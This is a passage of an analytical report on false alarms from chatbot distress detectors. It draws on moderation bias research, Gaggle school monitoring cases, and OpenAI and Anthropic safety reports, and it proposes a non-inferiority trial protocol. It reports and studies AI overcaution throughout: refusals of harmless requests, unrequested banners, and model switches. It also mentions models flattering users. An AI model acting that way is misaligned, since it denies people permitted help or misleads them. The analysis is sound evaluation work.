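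Missed cases are easier to study among autistic people because a higher share of them have suicidal thoughts. The comparison needs about 200 at-risk people in each group. If "at risk" meant having intense suicidal thoughts at least once a week, and the rates in the table held, researchers would need about 800 autistic participants and 5,400 non-autistic ones to find that many. They would need a separate estimate for people with ADHD, because these surveys did not report their rates.

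## Evidence from content moderation and school monitoring

Researchers have studied unequal false alarms the longest in content moderation, the detection of hate speech and abuse online. Software that scans schoolchildren's writing for signs of self-harm is more like a distress detector, but most evidence about it comes from journalists and court cases.

### How a classifier learns to penalise a way of speaking

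Suppose a company trains a classifier on 10,000 comments, 1,000 of which its annotators labelled abusive. The word "gay" appears in 60 of the abusive comments and 90 of the harmless ones. So 40% of comments with the word are abusive, compared with about 10% of the rest. A classifier trained to match the labels can predict them better by raising a comment's score whenever the word appears. A harmless comment such as "I'm gay and my family has been great about it" would then score higher than an otherwise similar comment without the word.

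*Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) traces the research on this problem. In 2018 Lucas Dixon and colleagues showed that words for identities become false signs of toxicity when they appear too often in abusive training examples. A year later Maarten Sap and colleagues found a second cause in the labels. Annotators tended to misread African American English, a dialect spoken by many Black Americans, and models trained on their labels repeated the mistake. Tweets in the dialect were up to twice as likely as others to be labelled "offensive". Annotators who were told a tweet's probable dialect called fewer of these tweets offensive.

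Testing a classifier on the same annotators' labels would not reveal the second problem. Collecting more text wouldn't necessarily help either. Sabadin and colleagues point out that African American English is a variety of English, the language for which developers have the most data.

Training on the right examples can help, though. HateCheck, a 2021 test suite, included harmless sentences containing swear words or reclaimed slurs, which are insults that the targeted group has adopted for itself. The four models tested handled the swearing almost perfectly but classified only about 18% to 40% of the sentences with reclaimed slurs correctly. HateCheck attributes the difference to training data with plenty of harmless swearing but very few harmless uses of slurs. If that explanation is right, a distress detector trained on plenty of harmless fiction about death might learn not to flag novelists.

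### Reclaimed slurs

The problem persists in newer models. Chance and Chang (2026), in *Policy Over Purpose*, tested nine systems on 300 posts, 100 for each of three slurs: the n-word, the f-word for gay men and the b-word for women. The systems were four moderation models, four general-purpose language models and Perspective API, an older scoring service that is being retired. At least five members of the relevant community had labelled each post, and the majority decided whether the slur was reclaimed or derogatory.

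On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce, the systems' overall agreement with the majority ranged from −0.10 to 0.30. It was worst for the n-word, where nearly every system scored below zero and the best reached 0.04. One moderation model, WildGuard, flagged every reclaimed post and almost every derogatory one, so it was apparently reacting to the slur alone. (Its developers designed it to check requests to chatbots, which may explain part of this.)

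The labels are a weak standard, however. *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (Chance, Pattichis and colleagues, 2026) reports that its annotators hardly agreed on whether a slur was reclaimed, with agreement beyond chance of 0.21 for the b-word, 0.10 for the f-word and −0.03 for the n-word. The systems also did best on the b-word and worst on the n-word. Even a model that understood every post perfectly could not match labels that are close to random, so some of the apparent failure on Black users' language may come from the labels.

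The annotators and the models also answered slightly different questions. The annotators had to assume that each author belonged to the community in question, while the models' basic prompt included no information about the author.

In another comparison, Chance and colleagues asked annotators whether a moderation system should report each post, first if its author belonged to the community and then if not. For posts containing the n-word, Perspective's scores differed from the share of annotators who wanted a report by an average of 0.42 when the author was assumed to be a member and 0.14 when the author was assumed to be an outsider. Perspective therefore scored these posts roughly as the annotators would have if every author were an outsider. Only six people annotated these posts, and Chance and colleagues recruited through AI research groups, so the exact figures may not hold more widely.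 But a text classifier usually has no information about who is writing. A distress detector has the same limitation when it processes a first-person account of despair that a novelist might have written.

A company might try to fix this by adding an exception to the detector's instructions. Chance and Chang did so with ShieldGemma, Google's moderation model, by telling it that reclaimed language was allowed. Its average estimated probability that a post broke the rules fell by 0.13 for reclaimed posts and by 0.06 for derogatory ones. The instruction widened the gap slightly, but much of its effect was to make the model more lenient toward both kinds of post. Telling a distress detector that fiction is harmless might similarly work in part like raising its threshold, causing it to miss more crises.

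### Flags on words for people

*Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) audited four filters that remove text from training data and three guardrails, which are models that check a chatbot's inputs or outputs. The audit used sentences from Common Crawl, a large public copy of the web. The table shows how often two of the guardrails flagged sentences that mention different groups.

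| Sentences mentioning | Llama-Guard | Qwen3Guard |
|---|---|---|
| Transgender people | 38.1% | 68.3% |
| Cisgender people | 21.5% | 43.6% |
| Women | 30.1% | 56.5% |
| Men | 19.4% | 42.1% |

These rates are high partly because the comparison used only sentences that at least one filter had flagged. They also count all flags, including correct ones. If web pages that mention transgender people contain more pornography or abuse than other pages, an accurate guardrail would flag them more often.

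In the audit's most extreme result, Llama-Guard flagged 95.9% of sentences mentioning Central Americans, against 26.2% for other regions. But a plain list of sexual words flagged 99.3% of the Central American sentences, which suggests that many of them came from sexual material. Either an unfair guardrail or an unrepresentative set of web pages could produce such a gap.

Stranisci and colleagues asked two linguistics students to check 500 of the sentences. The students agreed with each other on 85% of them, and would have kept 88.5% of those that a filter flagged and 91.3% of those that a guardrail flagged. This is decent evidence that many of the flags were unnecessary, but the researchers deliberately included many sentences on which the systems disagreed. The students were also deciding whether to remove text from training data, and a person might keep an offensive sentence because removing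 it would do more harm.

### When a model reads dialect as anger

Distress detectors look for emotional states, so tests of emotion recognition are more relevant to them than tests of hate speech detection. *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger* (2025) examined 2.7 million tweets from the Los Angeles area. For a sample of tweets rich in African American English, it used labels only from African American annotators fluent in the dialect. Language models based on GPT and BERT wrongly detected anger more than twice as often in African American English as in general American English. Swearing correlated more strongly with the judgements of the models and of annotators from outside the community than with those of the fluent annotators.

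No one has shown the same gap for distress. If it did carry over, a detector might have a false positive rate of 1% for most users and 2% for speakers of the dialect. With a base rate of 0.15% and a sensitivity of 90% in both groups, about 12% of flags would be correct for most users, compared with about 6% for speakers of the dialect.

Average scores are less informative because they don't show how many texts cross the threshold for being flagged. *How AI Fails* (Ghimire, 2025) found that a widely used toxicity model scored text in African American English 1.8 times as high, on average, as text in standard English. If the averages were 0.05 and 0.09, hardly any of the texts might reach a threshold of 0.5, and the difference would affect almost nobody. If many texts sat just below the threshold, the same ratio could matter a great deal. Ghimire also presents an interactive tool in which users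 set the threshold and see how a seemingly neutral setting turns biased scores into unequal treatment.

The size of the penalty also varies between systems. *Not Safe for All* (2026) tested the safety filters of image generators on five English dialects. One filter blocked harmless prompts in Chicano English more often than those in standard English, by 28 percentage points. Another safety method, SLD, showed little such bias. A third system caught slightly fewer toxic prompts in dialect than in standard English. A company therefore can't tell from other systems' results whether its own detector is biased against a dialect.

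Sabadin and colleagues tested five open moderation systems in 11 languages. In 51 of the 55 combinations, the system was worse than native speakers at telling harmful messages from harmless lookalikes. They also found that if a report gives only false positives, the language a system handles worst can appear the most fairly treated. A distress detector that barely reacts to Arabic would raise few false alarms about Arabic speakers but miss most of their crises.

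### Two-thirds of the alerts in Lawrence

The company Gaggle monitors about six million students in roughly 1,500 American school districts. *‘Why does my boyfriend hit me?’* (Bryan and Lurye, 2025) describes how its system works. An algorithm scans what students write or search for on school laptops and accounts for signs of self-harm, violence or bullying. It sends a screenshot of anything suspicious to Gaggle's reviewers, who alert the school if they think the matter may be serious. If the danger seems imminent, the reviewers phone school officials, and in rare cases when nobody answers, they may ask the police to check on the student.

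Gaggle's monitoring software sent the school district in Lawrence, Kansas, more than 1,200 alerts in ten months. School officials judged almost two-thirds of them to be non-issues, according to an Associated Press analysis of district records reported in *Schools are using AI to spy on students* (Lurye, 2025). Over 200 of these false alarms came from homework. One student said the software had flagged her for editing a friend's college essay that contained the words "mental health".

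If Gaggle followed its usual procedure, its reviewers had looked at these alerts before the school received them. It is unknown how many false alarms the reviewers stopped, so the algorithm alone may have been wrong far more often. OpenAI also relies on human reviewers before it contacts a user's friend, and judging by the figures from Lawrence, a quick check by strangers can let many false alarms through.

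The false positive rate can't be calculated from the two-thirds figure because the number of harmless documents that Gaggle scanned is unknown. The error rate for suicide alerts is also unclear, since the total includes alerts about other subjects, such as suspected nudity. School officials could also have been mistaken, as a student whose poem they dismissed may have been in trouble, and some students flagged in the remaining third of alerts may have been fine.

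Figures like these are rare because, as Lurye notes, monitoring companies don't publish their rates of false alerts. The public learns them only where a school keeps its own count, and even then they can be hard to obtain. When student journalists in Lawrence asked for documents about the monitoring, the district took months to respond. Schneider (2026) reports in *Kansas students win records battle in ongoing AI lawsuit* that a federal judge ordered the district to pay more than $113,000 towards the students' legal fees.

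### One in four at the arts school

Gaggle flagged nearly 2,200 students in Vancouver, Washington, about 10% of the district's enrolment, between October 2023 and October 2024. At the Vancouver School of Arts and Academics, it flagged about one in four. The school called one of them, Bryn Foster, to the principal's office after she wrote a short story with a mildly violent scene. "I'm glad they're being safe about it," she told the reporters, "but I also think it can be a bit much."

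The arts school had more Gaggle alerts, but this is not enough to conclude that Gaggle misreads creative students, because at least three explanations would fit.

The arts students may have been at greater risk. Suppose that over the year Gaggle flagged 80% of at-risk students and 6% of the others at every school. About 5% of students in the district would then have to be at risk to produce its 10% alert rate, and about 26% at the arts school to produce its 25% rate. That 26% is roughly twice the share of Americans aged 18 to 25 who had serious thoughts of suicide in 2024, but Gaggle also looks for violence and bullying.

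The arts students may simply have written more. If every document has the same small chance of triggering an alert, 25% of students who wrote about 2.7 times as much on school accounts would have at least one alert, instead of 10%. Arts students could plausibly write that much more if they keep stories, scripts and portfolios on a school laptop.

Or the software may make more mistakes about what the arts school's students write. If about 5% of students were at risk at every school, the share of students not at risk who had an alert would have to rise from 6% to about 22% to explain the arts school's figure.

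There is still some reason to suspect that a larger share of the arts students had false alarms. If two-thirds of the alerted students in the Vancouver district had false alarms, the same proportion as among the alerts in Lawrence, then about 6.7% of all students had one. For the arts school's share to be that low, about 73% of its alerts would have to be correct, compared with 33% elsewhere. That could be true if its students were in much greater danger, but nobody has shown that they were.

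The district could tell these explanations apart much as a chatbot company could, by holding interviews soon after a random sample of alerts and recording how much students at each school wrote.

### What happened after the alerts

Students in Lawrence could lose their work to a false alarm. Gaggle wrongly detected nudity in photographs by members of one class and deleted the files from their school accounts before the principal's office questioned the students. Some could prove the mistake only because they had copies elsewhere. The district later adjusted the settings to reduce false alerts.

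Nine current and former students sued the district in August 2025. Lawrence Journal-World's *Lawrence school district sued in federal court* (2025) quotes their claim that administrators made one student describe every image in her art portfolio. The suit also alleges that Gaggle often intercepted students' requests to teachers or counsellors for mental health help before anyone received them. If that is true, the software delayed the conversations it was meant to start. A jury trial on these allegations is scheduled for January 2027. The district has replaced Gaggle with a similar product, ManagedMethods, and argues that it needs such software to comply with child-safety law, according to Lawrence Journal-World's *Federal judge orders Lawrence school district to pay attorney fees to students* (2026).

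The most serious case Lurye describes began with a joke in August 2023, when friends teased a 13-year-old girl in Tennessee about her tan and called her Mexican. When one asked about her plans for Thursday, she replied "on Thursday we kill all the Mexico's". Gaggle's software detected the message, and police arrested her that morning. Her mother says that officers strip-searched her and that she spent the night in a cell. A court later ordered eight weeks of house arrest.

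The software had flagged words that literally described a killing. Most of the harm came from how adults responded under a state law that requires schools to report any threat of mass violence. Gaggle's chief executive, Jeff Patterson, said that the school had not used the product as intended and that he wished it had treated the message as "a teachable moment". But a developer's intentions offer limited protection once someone else decides how to respond to an alert.

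Alerts can also lead to compulsory treatment. In Polk County, Florida, nearly 500 Gaggle alerts over four years led to 72 involuntary hospitalisations, about one for every seven alerts. These may include mistakes as well as hospitalisations that saved a life. Lurye quotes a lawyer who says many children remember the involuntary examination as traumatic.

Even a correct alert can expose something the student meant to keep private. The Vancouver district accidentally gave reporters almost 3,500 unredacted student documents. At least six students had written in them about being gay or transgender or about struggling with their gender, and the alerts may have revealed this to school staff. In Durham, North Carolina, an advocate told the school board that a self-harm alert had outed a student to an unsupportive family. The board voted to stop using Gaggle in 2023, although most staff in its surveys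 had found the software helpful.

Some students responded by avoiding the monitoring. Zoe Reiland, a student in Oklahoma, stopped searching for anything personal on her school laptop, including questions about her period. A Vancouver counsellor who thinks Gaggle is good at catching suicide risk and self-harm said that students "find a workaround once they know they are getting flagged".

The same counsellor said that many families had no idea their child was struggling until the school called. Officials in Lawrence credit the software with detecting dozens of imminent threats of suicide or violence. Near Seattle, a middle school student who may have been a victim of trafficking asked for help by writing messages that the student knew staff would read through Gaggle. These accounts suggest that monitoring can help some students, but they don't show how often it prevents harm. A 2023 RAND study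 found only "scant evidence" of either benefits or risks. Benjamin Boudreaux, who co-wrote the study, said that more alerts would not improve suicide prevention in a school with too few counsellors. Vancouver's contract with Gaggle cost $328,036 over three years, about as much as employing one more counsellor.

### How far the comparison holds for chatbots

A distress detector, like any classifier trained on labelled text, can learn a shortcut. But an identity word may be harder to dismiss as a false clue when the detector is looking for distress rather than abuse. Mentioning that you are gay does not make a comment abusive, but LGBTQ students are more likely than their peers to have suicidal thoughts, as Bryan and Lurye note. A slightly higher estimate of distress for a teenager who mentions being gay could therefore be accurate, while a greatly exaggerated one would be an error the company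 could correct.

The evidence on missing context applies in part to distress detectors. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) found that models misclassified tweets quoting or mentioning hate as hateful, and that many flags were wrong even among the highest-scoring tweets. Distress detectors may make the same mistake with messages that users paste in. The hate speech models were still useful for ranking, since about half of all hateful tweets were in the top 3.2% of scores. This suggests using such scores to decide what a human should read first, rather than acting on them automatically.

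Chatbots often have context that Gaggle lacks. A screenshot of a violent story may not show that a teacher assigned it, but a chatbot user has often just asked for help with a story. However, a school counsellor can correct a false alarm by meeting the student the next morning and learning that nothing is wrong, which a chatbot company can rarely do. One Vancouver counsellor said that she welcomed even unnecessary alerts as a chance to get to know students.

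False alarms about creative writing probably carry over to chatbots most directly. The documents that Gaggle flagged in Vancouver included poems and excerpts from role-play with AI chatbots, both of which also appear often in chatbot conversations. Some distress detectors flag fiction about suicide by design. Writers may be especially exposed because they show a chatbot their early drafts. Comedians who tried writing with language models in the study *A Robot Walks into a Bar* (2024) said that deciding what was too offensive was part of their process, and that moderation interfered before they could explore. A novelist's first attempt at a suicide scene may likewise be cruder and more alarming than the published one.

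The labels differ more, because members of a community may never agree on whether a slur is reclaimed, which depends on its meaning within that community. Being suicidal is a fact about a person that an interview can at least partly establish. The near-chance agreement on reclaimed slurs is therefore weak evidence of how accurate a distress detector could become.

The school cases also involved punishments that a chatbot's helpline banner can't impose, such as deleting a portfolio or putting a child in a cell, so they are a poor guide to the harm of mild interventions. They are a better guide to the harm of alerts that reach parents. OpenAI's message to a trusted contact does not quote the conversation, so it should be less likely to out a teenager than Gaggle's screenshots. But a worried parent will probably ask what the conversation was about, and a teenager who had been writing about being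 gay would then have to lie or explain.

Students often can't avoid monitoring. An Oklahoma district, for example, refused to let Reiland use her own laptop instead of a school one. Most chatbot users can leave, which limits the harm to them but can mislead the company about its detector's accuracy. Suppose that 200 of 10,000 users who are not in distress get false alarms every month because of how they write, and that half of them quit after the first. The next month, the detector wrongly flags 100 of the remaining 9,900. Its false positive rate has fallen from 2% to about 1% without any change to the detector.

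## How to show that other users are not made worse off

To show that a detector does not harm users who are not at risk, a company has to compare how those users fare with and without an intervention. OpenAI and Anthropic have published results that partly address this, but neither reports what happened to people a detector wrongly flagged.

### What the companies have reported

In May 2026, OpenAI tested whether adding a safety summary made ChatGPT's replies worse in everyday chats. It found the replies "broadly comparable", with "no meaningful user preference" between them. The announcement doesn't define "meaningful" or give the number of chats, a margin of error, or separate results for any group of users.

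It is also unclear whether the chats came from people for whom ChatGPT would have written a summary in practice. ChatGPT is supposed to use a summary only when it is relevant to a serious safety concern. If ChatGPT correctly ignored the summaries in most of the test chats, the paired replies would have been nearly identical, and users would have had no reason to prefer either.

In December 2025, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 refused 0.075% of harmless requests about suicide and self-harm, and that Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.1 refused none. The test used synthetic requests, each a single message with no conversation before it, and left out the system prompt that Claude receives in Anthropic's own app. Anthropic put fiction and indirect expressions of distress into a separate category of ambiguous requests and gave no refusal rate for it, so the 0.075% may not cover any requests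 like the novelist's.

Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 gives refusal rates with and without the system prompt for requests in seven languages.

| Model | Without a system prompt | On Claude.ai |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0% | 0.45% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.09% | 0.45% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.15% | 0.45% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0% | 0.43% |

The system prompt raises refusals slightly, but in simulated longer conversations about suicide and self-harm, it increased the share in which Fable 5.1 behaved appropriately throughout from 60% to 94%. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5.5, released later that month, "rarely over-refused benign requests" and handled mental health about as well as Opus 5.

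These rates are low, but the tests behind them are fairly small. Fable 5.1's rate is 0.45%, plus or minus 0.34 percentage points. If that is an ordinary 95% interval, Anthropic graded about 1,500 replies, and about seven were refusals. If all seven were in one language, and each language had an equal share of the requests, the refusal rate in that language would be above 3%.

Users can also be made worse off without a refusal. Claude could write the novelist's scene but tone it down, add a paragraph about helplines or ask whether she is safe, and Anthropic would count none of these as a refusal. Anthropic also ran the tests without the extra safeguards in its live service, so the tests don't measure the effect of the helpline banner. The December 2025 tests of longer conversations did check whether Claude offered resources "without being overbearing". But they combined this with several other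 criteria in a single score, 86% for Opus 4.5, so the remaining 14% could be mostly cases where Claude was overbearing or mostly cases where it offered too little help.

Other published tests give needless caution even less weight. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that an update raised ChatGPT's mental health score from 0.273 to 0.926 on a set of difficult conversations. The score is the share of replies that contain nothing OpenAI's policies disallow, so a chatbot that answered every message with a hotline number would presumably do very well. The rubric in *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* counts false alarms but classes them as "suboptimal but low potential for harm". If a simulated user shows no sign of risk, raters mark the other four parts of the rubric "not relevant", including the one on whether the conversation was supportive. A chatbot could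 therefore question a contented person about suicide for twenty turns and still be rated no worse than "suboptimal".

### How an average can hide the harm

Suppose a company measures satisfaction on a scale from 0 to 100. A new intervention lowers the scores of 2% of users by 20 points each and leaves everyone else's unchanged. The average falls by 0.4 points, which looks negligible.

A fall of 0.4 points in the average would also be hard to detect. If individual scores typically vary by about 25 points around the average, detecting it reliably would take about 61,000 users with the intervention and as many without it. If the company could identify the affected users and compare only them, about 25 in each group would be enough to detect their 20-point fall.

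Preference tests dilute harm in the same way. An intervention might change the reply in only 2% of chats, with people preferring the old reply 90% of the time in those chats. If they choose at random in the other 98%, the old reply wins 50.8% of all comparisons. A company would need about 31,000 comparisons to distinguish that reliably from an even split, and might reasonably conclude that the result shows no meaningful preference.

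Safety classifiers for other subjects have already produced this pattern. Claude Fable 5 hands some requests about biology and cybersecurity to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports that one testing firm, Artificial Analysis, saw this happen on roughly 8% of its tasks, mostly science questions. Another, Vals AI, found that the model refused nearly 100% of questions on biology and cybersecurity. A biologist and a copywriter could look at the same 8% and have completely different experiences of the product. (Those classifiers are meant to stop misuse, and the two firms used different tests, so the figures can't be transferred to distress detectors.)

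### Why "no significant difference" is not enough

A difference is statistically significant if chance alone would rarely produce one so large. Small tests often miss real differences, so finding no significant difference may only mean that the test was too small.

Suppose that 80% of 200 users complete a task without an intervention and 76% of another 200 complete it with one. The four-point drop is not statistically significant, but the 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of about 12 points to a gain of about 4, so serious harm remains possible. In a very large test, even a drop that few people would care about can be significant, such as a fall from 80% to 79.7% with 200,000 users in each group.

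OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), which reports safety tests of ChatGPT's August models, defines "comparably" as "no statistically significant difference". In simulated conversations about emotional reliance on the chatbot, the share of replies that broke OpenAI's rules rose from 1.1% for the previous model to 3.9% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI still described the models as largely comparable on this set of tests, apart from a significant decline on self-harm.

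Some of these tests may have been unable to detect even large changes. In the same document, the score on difficult conversations with teenagers about eating disorders rose from 0.635 to 0.808, yet OpenAI reports no statistically significant differences in its tests for teenagers. With about 100 conversations per model, an ordinary comparison would usually find a gap of that size significant. A test too imprecise to confirm a gain of 17 points can't rule out a loss of nearly that size.

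Experiments on live users don't automatically solve the problem. The model's self-harm score fell from 0.967 to 0.901 in simulated conversations, but OpenAI saw no increase in undesirable responses when it tried the model on real users. Either the simulated conversations were unrepresentative or the live experiment was too small to reveal the decline. OpenAI had described the second possibility nine months earlier in its *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025), where it warned that its live measurements had "wide error bars" because bad replies in sensitive conversations are extremely rare and the experiments were relatively small.

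### How a non-inferiority test works

In a non-inferiority test, the company must show that any loss is smaller than a limit it fixed in advance. It starts by assuming that the intervention does unacceptable harm and needs enough evidence to reject that assumption, whereas in an ordinary test it would assume no difference and look for evidence of one.

The company first chooses an outcome, such as the share of users who complete the task they came for. It then sets a margin, the largest loss it would accept. After the trial, it calculates a one-sided confidence limit, meaning a worst plausible value for the change. If p₁ is the success rate with the intervention, p₀ the rate without it and SE the standard error of the difference (a measure of how much it would vary by chance), the limit at 5% error is

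L = (p₁ − p₀) − 1.645 × SE

With a margin of 2 percentage points, the intervention passes if L is above −2 points. If L is lower, the company has not shown that the intervention is acceptable, even if the measured loss is small.

The number of users needed in each arm of the trial is approximately

n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × 2p(1 − p) / m²

where p is the success rate, m is the margin, and 0.842 corresponds to an 80% chance of passing if the intervention really does no harm. With p at 80% and m at 2 points, n is about 4,950. The table shows three possible results of a trial that size, with 80% success in the arm without the intervention.

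| Success with the intervention | Plausible range for the change | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 79.5% | −1.8 to +0.8 points | Passes |
| 79.0% | −2.3 to +0.3 points | Not shown to be acceptable |
| 76.0% | −5.4 to −2.6 points | Shown to be worse than the margin |

An ordinary test would show no significant difference in either of the first two rows. The second row fails the non-inferiority test, though, because the true loss could exceed 2 points. A company with that result can collect more data, improve the intervention or drop it.

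The calculation assumes that the intervention has no effect. If it actually makes users half a point worse off, the company needs about 8,900 users per arm for the same chance of passing. If it has no effect, a margin of 1 point would require nearly 20,000 users per arm, and a margin of 5 points would require fewer than 800, which may be all that a small mental health service can manage.

If the test is applied to all users at once, it can miss severe harm to a small group because it measures only the average. Suppose the intervention made the chatbot fail every task for 2% of users, cutting their success rate from 80% to zero. Overall success would fall by only 1.6 points, so the intervention would still pass a large enough trial with a 2-point margin.

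The company therefore has to meet the margin within each group it cares about. If a group makes up 2% of users and the company samples at random, it needs about 247,000 people per arm to include 4,950 from that group. It can avoid this by oversampling, or recruiting more of the group than its share of users. The company can use its records to select 4,950 heavy users or people who write a lot of fiction per arm, but it would need autistic users to volunteer.

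Even a subgroup's average can hide harm. If the detector wrongly flags 5% of heavy users during the trial and the intervention lowers their task success by 20 points, the average for all heavy users falls by only 1 point and the intervention can still pass. The most important comparison is therefore between wrongly flagged users who received the intervention and wrongly flagged users who did not. To identify the second group, the company has to run the detector on everyone in the trial.

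A company should also compare the current product with a version that has no intervention for the same kind of user, or with a fixed earlier version. If it tests each change only against the previous version, it could accept five changes in a row that each make the product just under 2 points worse, and end up with a product almost 10 points worse.

### A full protocol

The company should publish which outcomes it will measure, how much worse each may get before it counts as harm, and which subgroups it will analyze before it sees any results, so that it can't choose them to suit the data. People from the groups that complain about false alarms should help set the margins. For example, a novelist may be willing to close a banner ten times a month but not to accept even one change of model halfway through a chapter.

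The company then runs the new detector silently. The detector scores conversations and records where it would have intervened, but users see no change. Existing protections stay on. Suppose the company now shows a banner at scores above 0.7 and wants to lower the threshold to 0.5. The doctoral student whose message scored 0.62 gets no banner today and would get none during the silent run, so the run leaves her no worse off.

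Clinicians next label a sample of conversations, including some that the detector would not have flagged. The procedure in *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* is a useful model. Three trained clinicians rated each conversation independently, without knowing which chatbot had produced it, and the researchers checked agreement after every 30 conversations. All three chose the same rating about 75% of the time. The raters in a trial should see only the text up to the flag, because a user angered by a hotline message might otherwise look more distressed than one who never saw it.

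A large company could manage the workload. Labelling 9,900 conversations, enough for two arms of 4,950, would take 825 hours at five minutes each, or 2,475 hours if three clinicians labelled each conversation. Finding enough people would be easier. If ChatGPT has 900 million weekly users, a detector that wrongly flags 0.1% of them would flag about 900,000 people a week, including roughly 18,000 from a group that makes up 2% of users. Only some would score close to the threshold, so the trial might need several weeks.

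The company then randomises the intervention, but only for scores near the threshold. In the example, everybody above 0.7 would still see the banner, nobody below 0.5 would, and a random half of the users in between would. The company should randomise by user rather than by conversation, because someone who sees a banner on Monday may write differently on Tuesday.

Results from randomising near the threshold apply only to people with middling scores. A novelist's frank suicide scene might score 0.95, and the trial would not show how the intervention affects her. For high scores, the company could give everybody a banner and randomise something additional, such as a switch of model. It could also compare people who scored just under an existing threshold with people who scored just over it. Only the second group received the intervention, but the two should be alike in most other respects.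 This comparison doesn't require withholding the intervention from anyone who would normally receive it.

Four outcomes cover most of the complaints that users have made.

The main measure is task success. Raters see the user's request and the replies that followed, with any banner removed, and judge whether the user got what they asked for. For the student, that might be a corrected set of footnotes.

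In a blind preference test, users compare two replies without knowing which came from the system with the intervention. This works when the intervention is a safety summary or a change of model. Because users judge the two replies side by side, the test can miss how jarring it is when the chatbot's voice changes in the middle of a long conversation, so some comparisons should show several turns.

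Abandonment is how often people leave the conversation or stop using the service. The company has to keep these people in its analysis. Suppose that 80% of users complete their task without the intervention. With it, 10% leave as soon as it appears, and 82% of those who stay complete their task. The success rate rises to 82% if the company counts only those who stayed, but falls to 73.8% if it counts those who left as failures. Vals AI handled a similar problem sensibly when it tested Claude Fable 5, by publishing one set of scores that included the older model's answers and another that counted every refusal as a failure.

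Self-censorship takes longer to appear. The company could compare how often people in each arm write about grief, anger or dark fiction in the month before the trial and the month after. It should also ask them whether they have left anything out for fear of how the chatbot would react, since a fall in sad messages might only mean they feel better.

For each outcome, the company would report the change and its plausible range for wrongly flagged users and for everyone in the trial, broken down by subgroup and amount of use. Heavy users need their own figures, partly because they encounter the detector more often. A loss of half a point per flag may be tolerable for someone flagged once a year but not every week.

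Users also need a way to appeal, during the trial and afterwards. Someone who sees a banner or learns of a safety note should be able to report it as wrong, have a person check it and get an inaccurate note deleted. Some people in real danger will deny it, so an appeal shouldn't turn off detection, but it could shrink the banner to a small icon for the rest of the conversation. The number of appeals won't measure the false alarm rate, but a sudden increase would be a useful warning.

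Monitoring has to continue after launch because the models and their users change. OpenAI continues to measure bad replies in sensitive conversations after it releases a model, and says the results help it decide whether to add measures such as routing to safer models. It could use the same system to measure needless caution. It could also keep a small random group near the detector's threshold without the intervention, to tell whether a later fall in task success came from the detector or something else.

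### Objections to the protocol

The most serious objection is that some people in the arm without the intervention will be at risk. Their number depends on the intervention. In the earlier example, where a missed crisis was 1,000 times as bad as a needless banner, the threshold for showing a banner was a risk of about 0.1%. If 4,950 people near that threshold saw no banner, about five of them would be at risk. If a banner saves the life of one in 10,000 at-risk people who see it, the chance that someone dies because the trial withheld it is about one in 2,000. The chatbot would still be trained to respond to anyone who described a crisis.

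For alerts to relatives, the earlier threshold was 4.8%, so about 238 of the 4,950 would be at risk. Withholding an alert from that many people just to find out how much alerts annoy others would be hard to defend. The company could instead randomise the wording of the alert or how the chatbot explains it, and interview people who received mistaken alerts to learn about the harm.

Even a trial of banners needs an independent board that can stop it, and the company should get users' consent in advance. But if the company never runs a trial, it keeps imposing an intervention on millions of people without knowing how much good or harm it does. When a trial gradually adds a new intervention, as in the example with scores between 0.5 and 0.7, nobody loses a protection they already had.

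Privacy is a problem because clinicians would have to read some very personal conversations, many of them from people the detector had wrongly flagged. The company can limit this by asking for permission, removing names and places, and giving outside researchers only labels and totals. People who agree may differ from people who refuse, but the company can partly check for this by comparing how often the detector flags each group, without anyone reading the refusers' messages. Users who already object to being monitored may still find the exercise offensive, and should be able to refuse without losing any features.

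Satisfaction can be a poor guide to well-being. People often like being agreed with, and a chatbot that encourages a delusion may get excellent ratings from the person it is harming. Anthropic had its models continue old conversations in which Claude may have been too flattering. Haiku 4.5 corrected course 37% of the time and Opus 4.5 only 10%. Anthropic attributed Haiku's better result to training that encouraged it to push back. The company said this could feel excessive to users, and it had reduced the tendency in Opus 4.5. In a trial that measured only satisfaction, the more flattering model might have scored higher.

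This is a good reason to make task success the main outcome and to separate users whom clinicians judged to be well from those at risk in the analysis. The company should also be careful in interpreting abandonment, since a heavy user who closes the chatbot and phones a friend may be better off. A short questionnaire a month later on mood, sleep and social contact would help distinguish that user from one who left in disgust. But the company shouldn't use concern for well-being to dismiss every complaint. If a healthy adult wanted help with a chapter and got a worse chapter, the company has made her worse off, whatever it thinks of the time she spends writing with a chatbot.

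Finally, if a company tests many subgroups, some may pass by chance. Suppose it tests 20 separate groups at 5% error, and the true loss in each is exactly 2 points, the smallest loss that the margin forbids. There is a 64% chance that at least one group will pass anyway, and the company could publicise only the passes. Requiring every group to pass prevents this, but a harmless intervention would then probably fail. If it has an 80% chance of passing in each of the 20 groups, its chance of passing in all of them is about 1%.

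A larger trial can fix that, but the company would need about 12,400 people per arm in each group, instead of 4,950, for the intervention to have an 80% chance of passing in every group. A cheaper solution is to name a few main groups in advance, such as heavy users, fiction writers and autistic volunteers, and require the intervention to pass in all of them. The company would still publish results for the other groups, but would treat a bad result as a reason to run a second trial on new users from that group.
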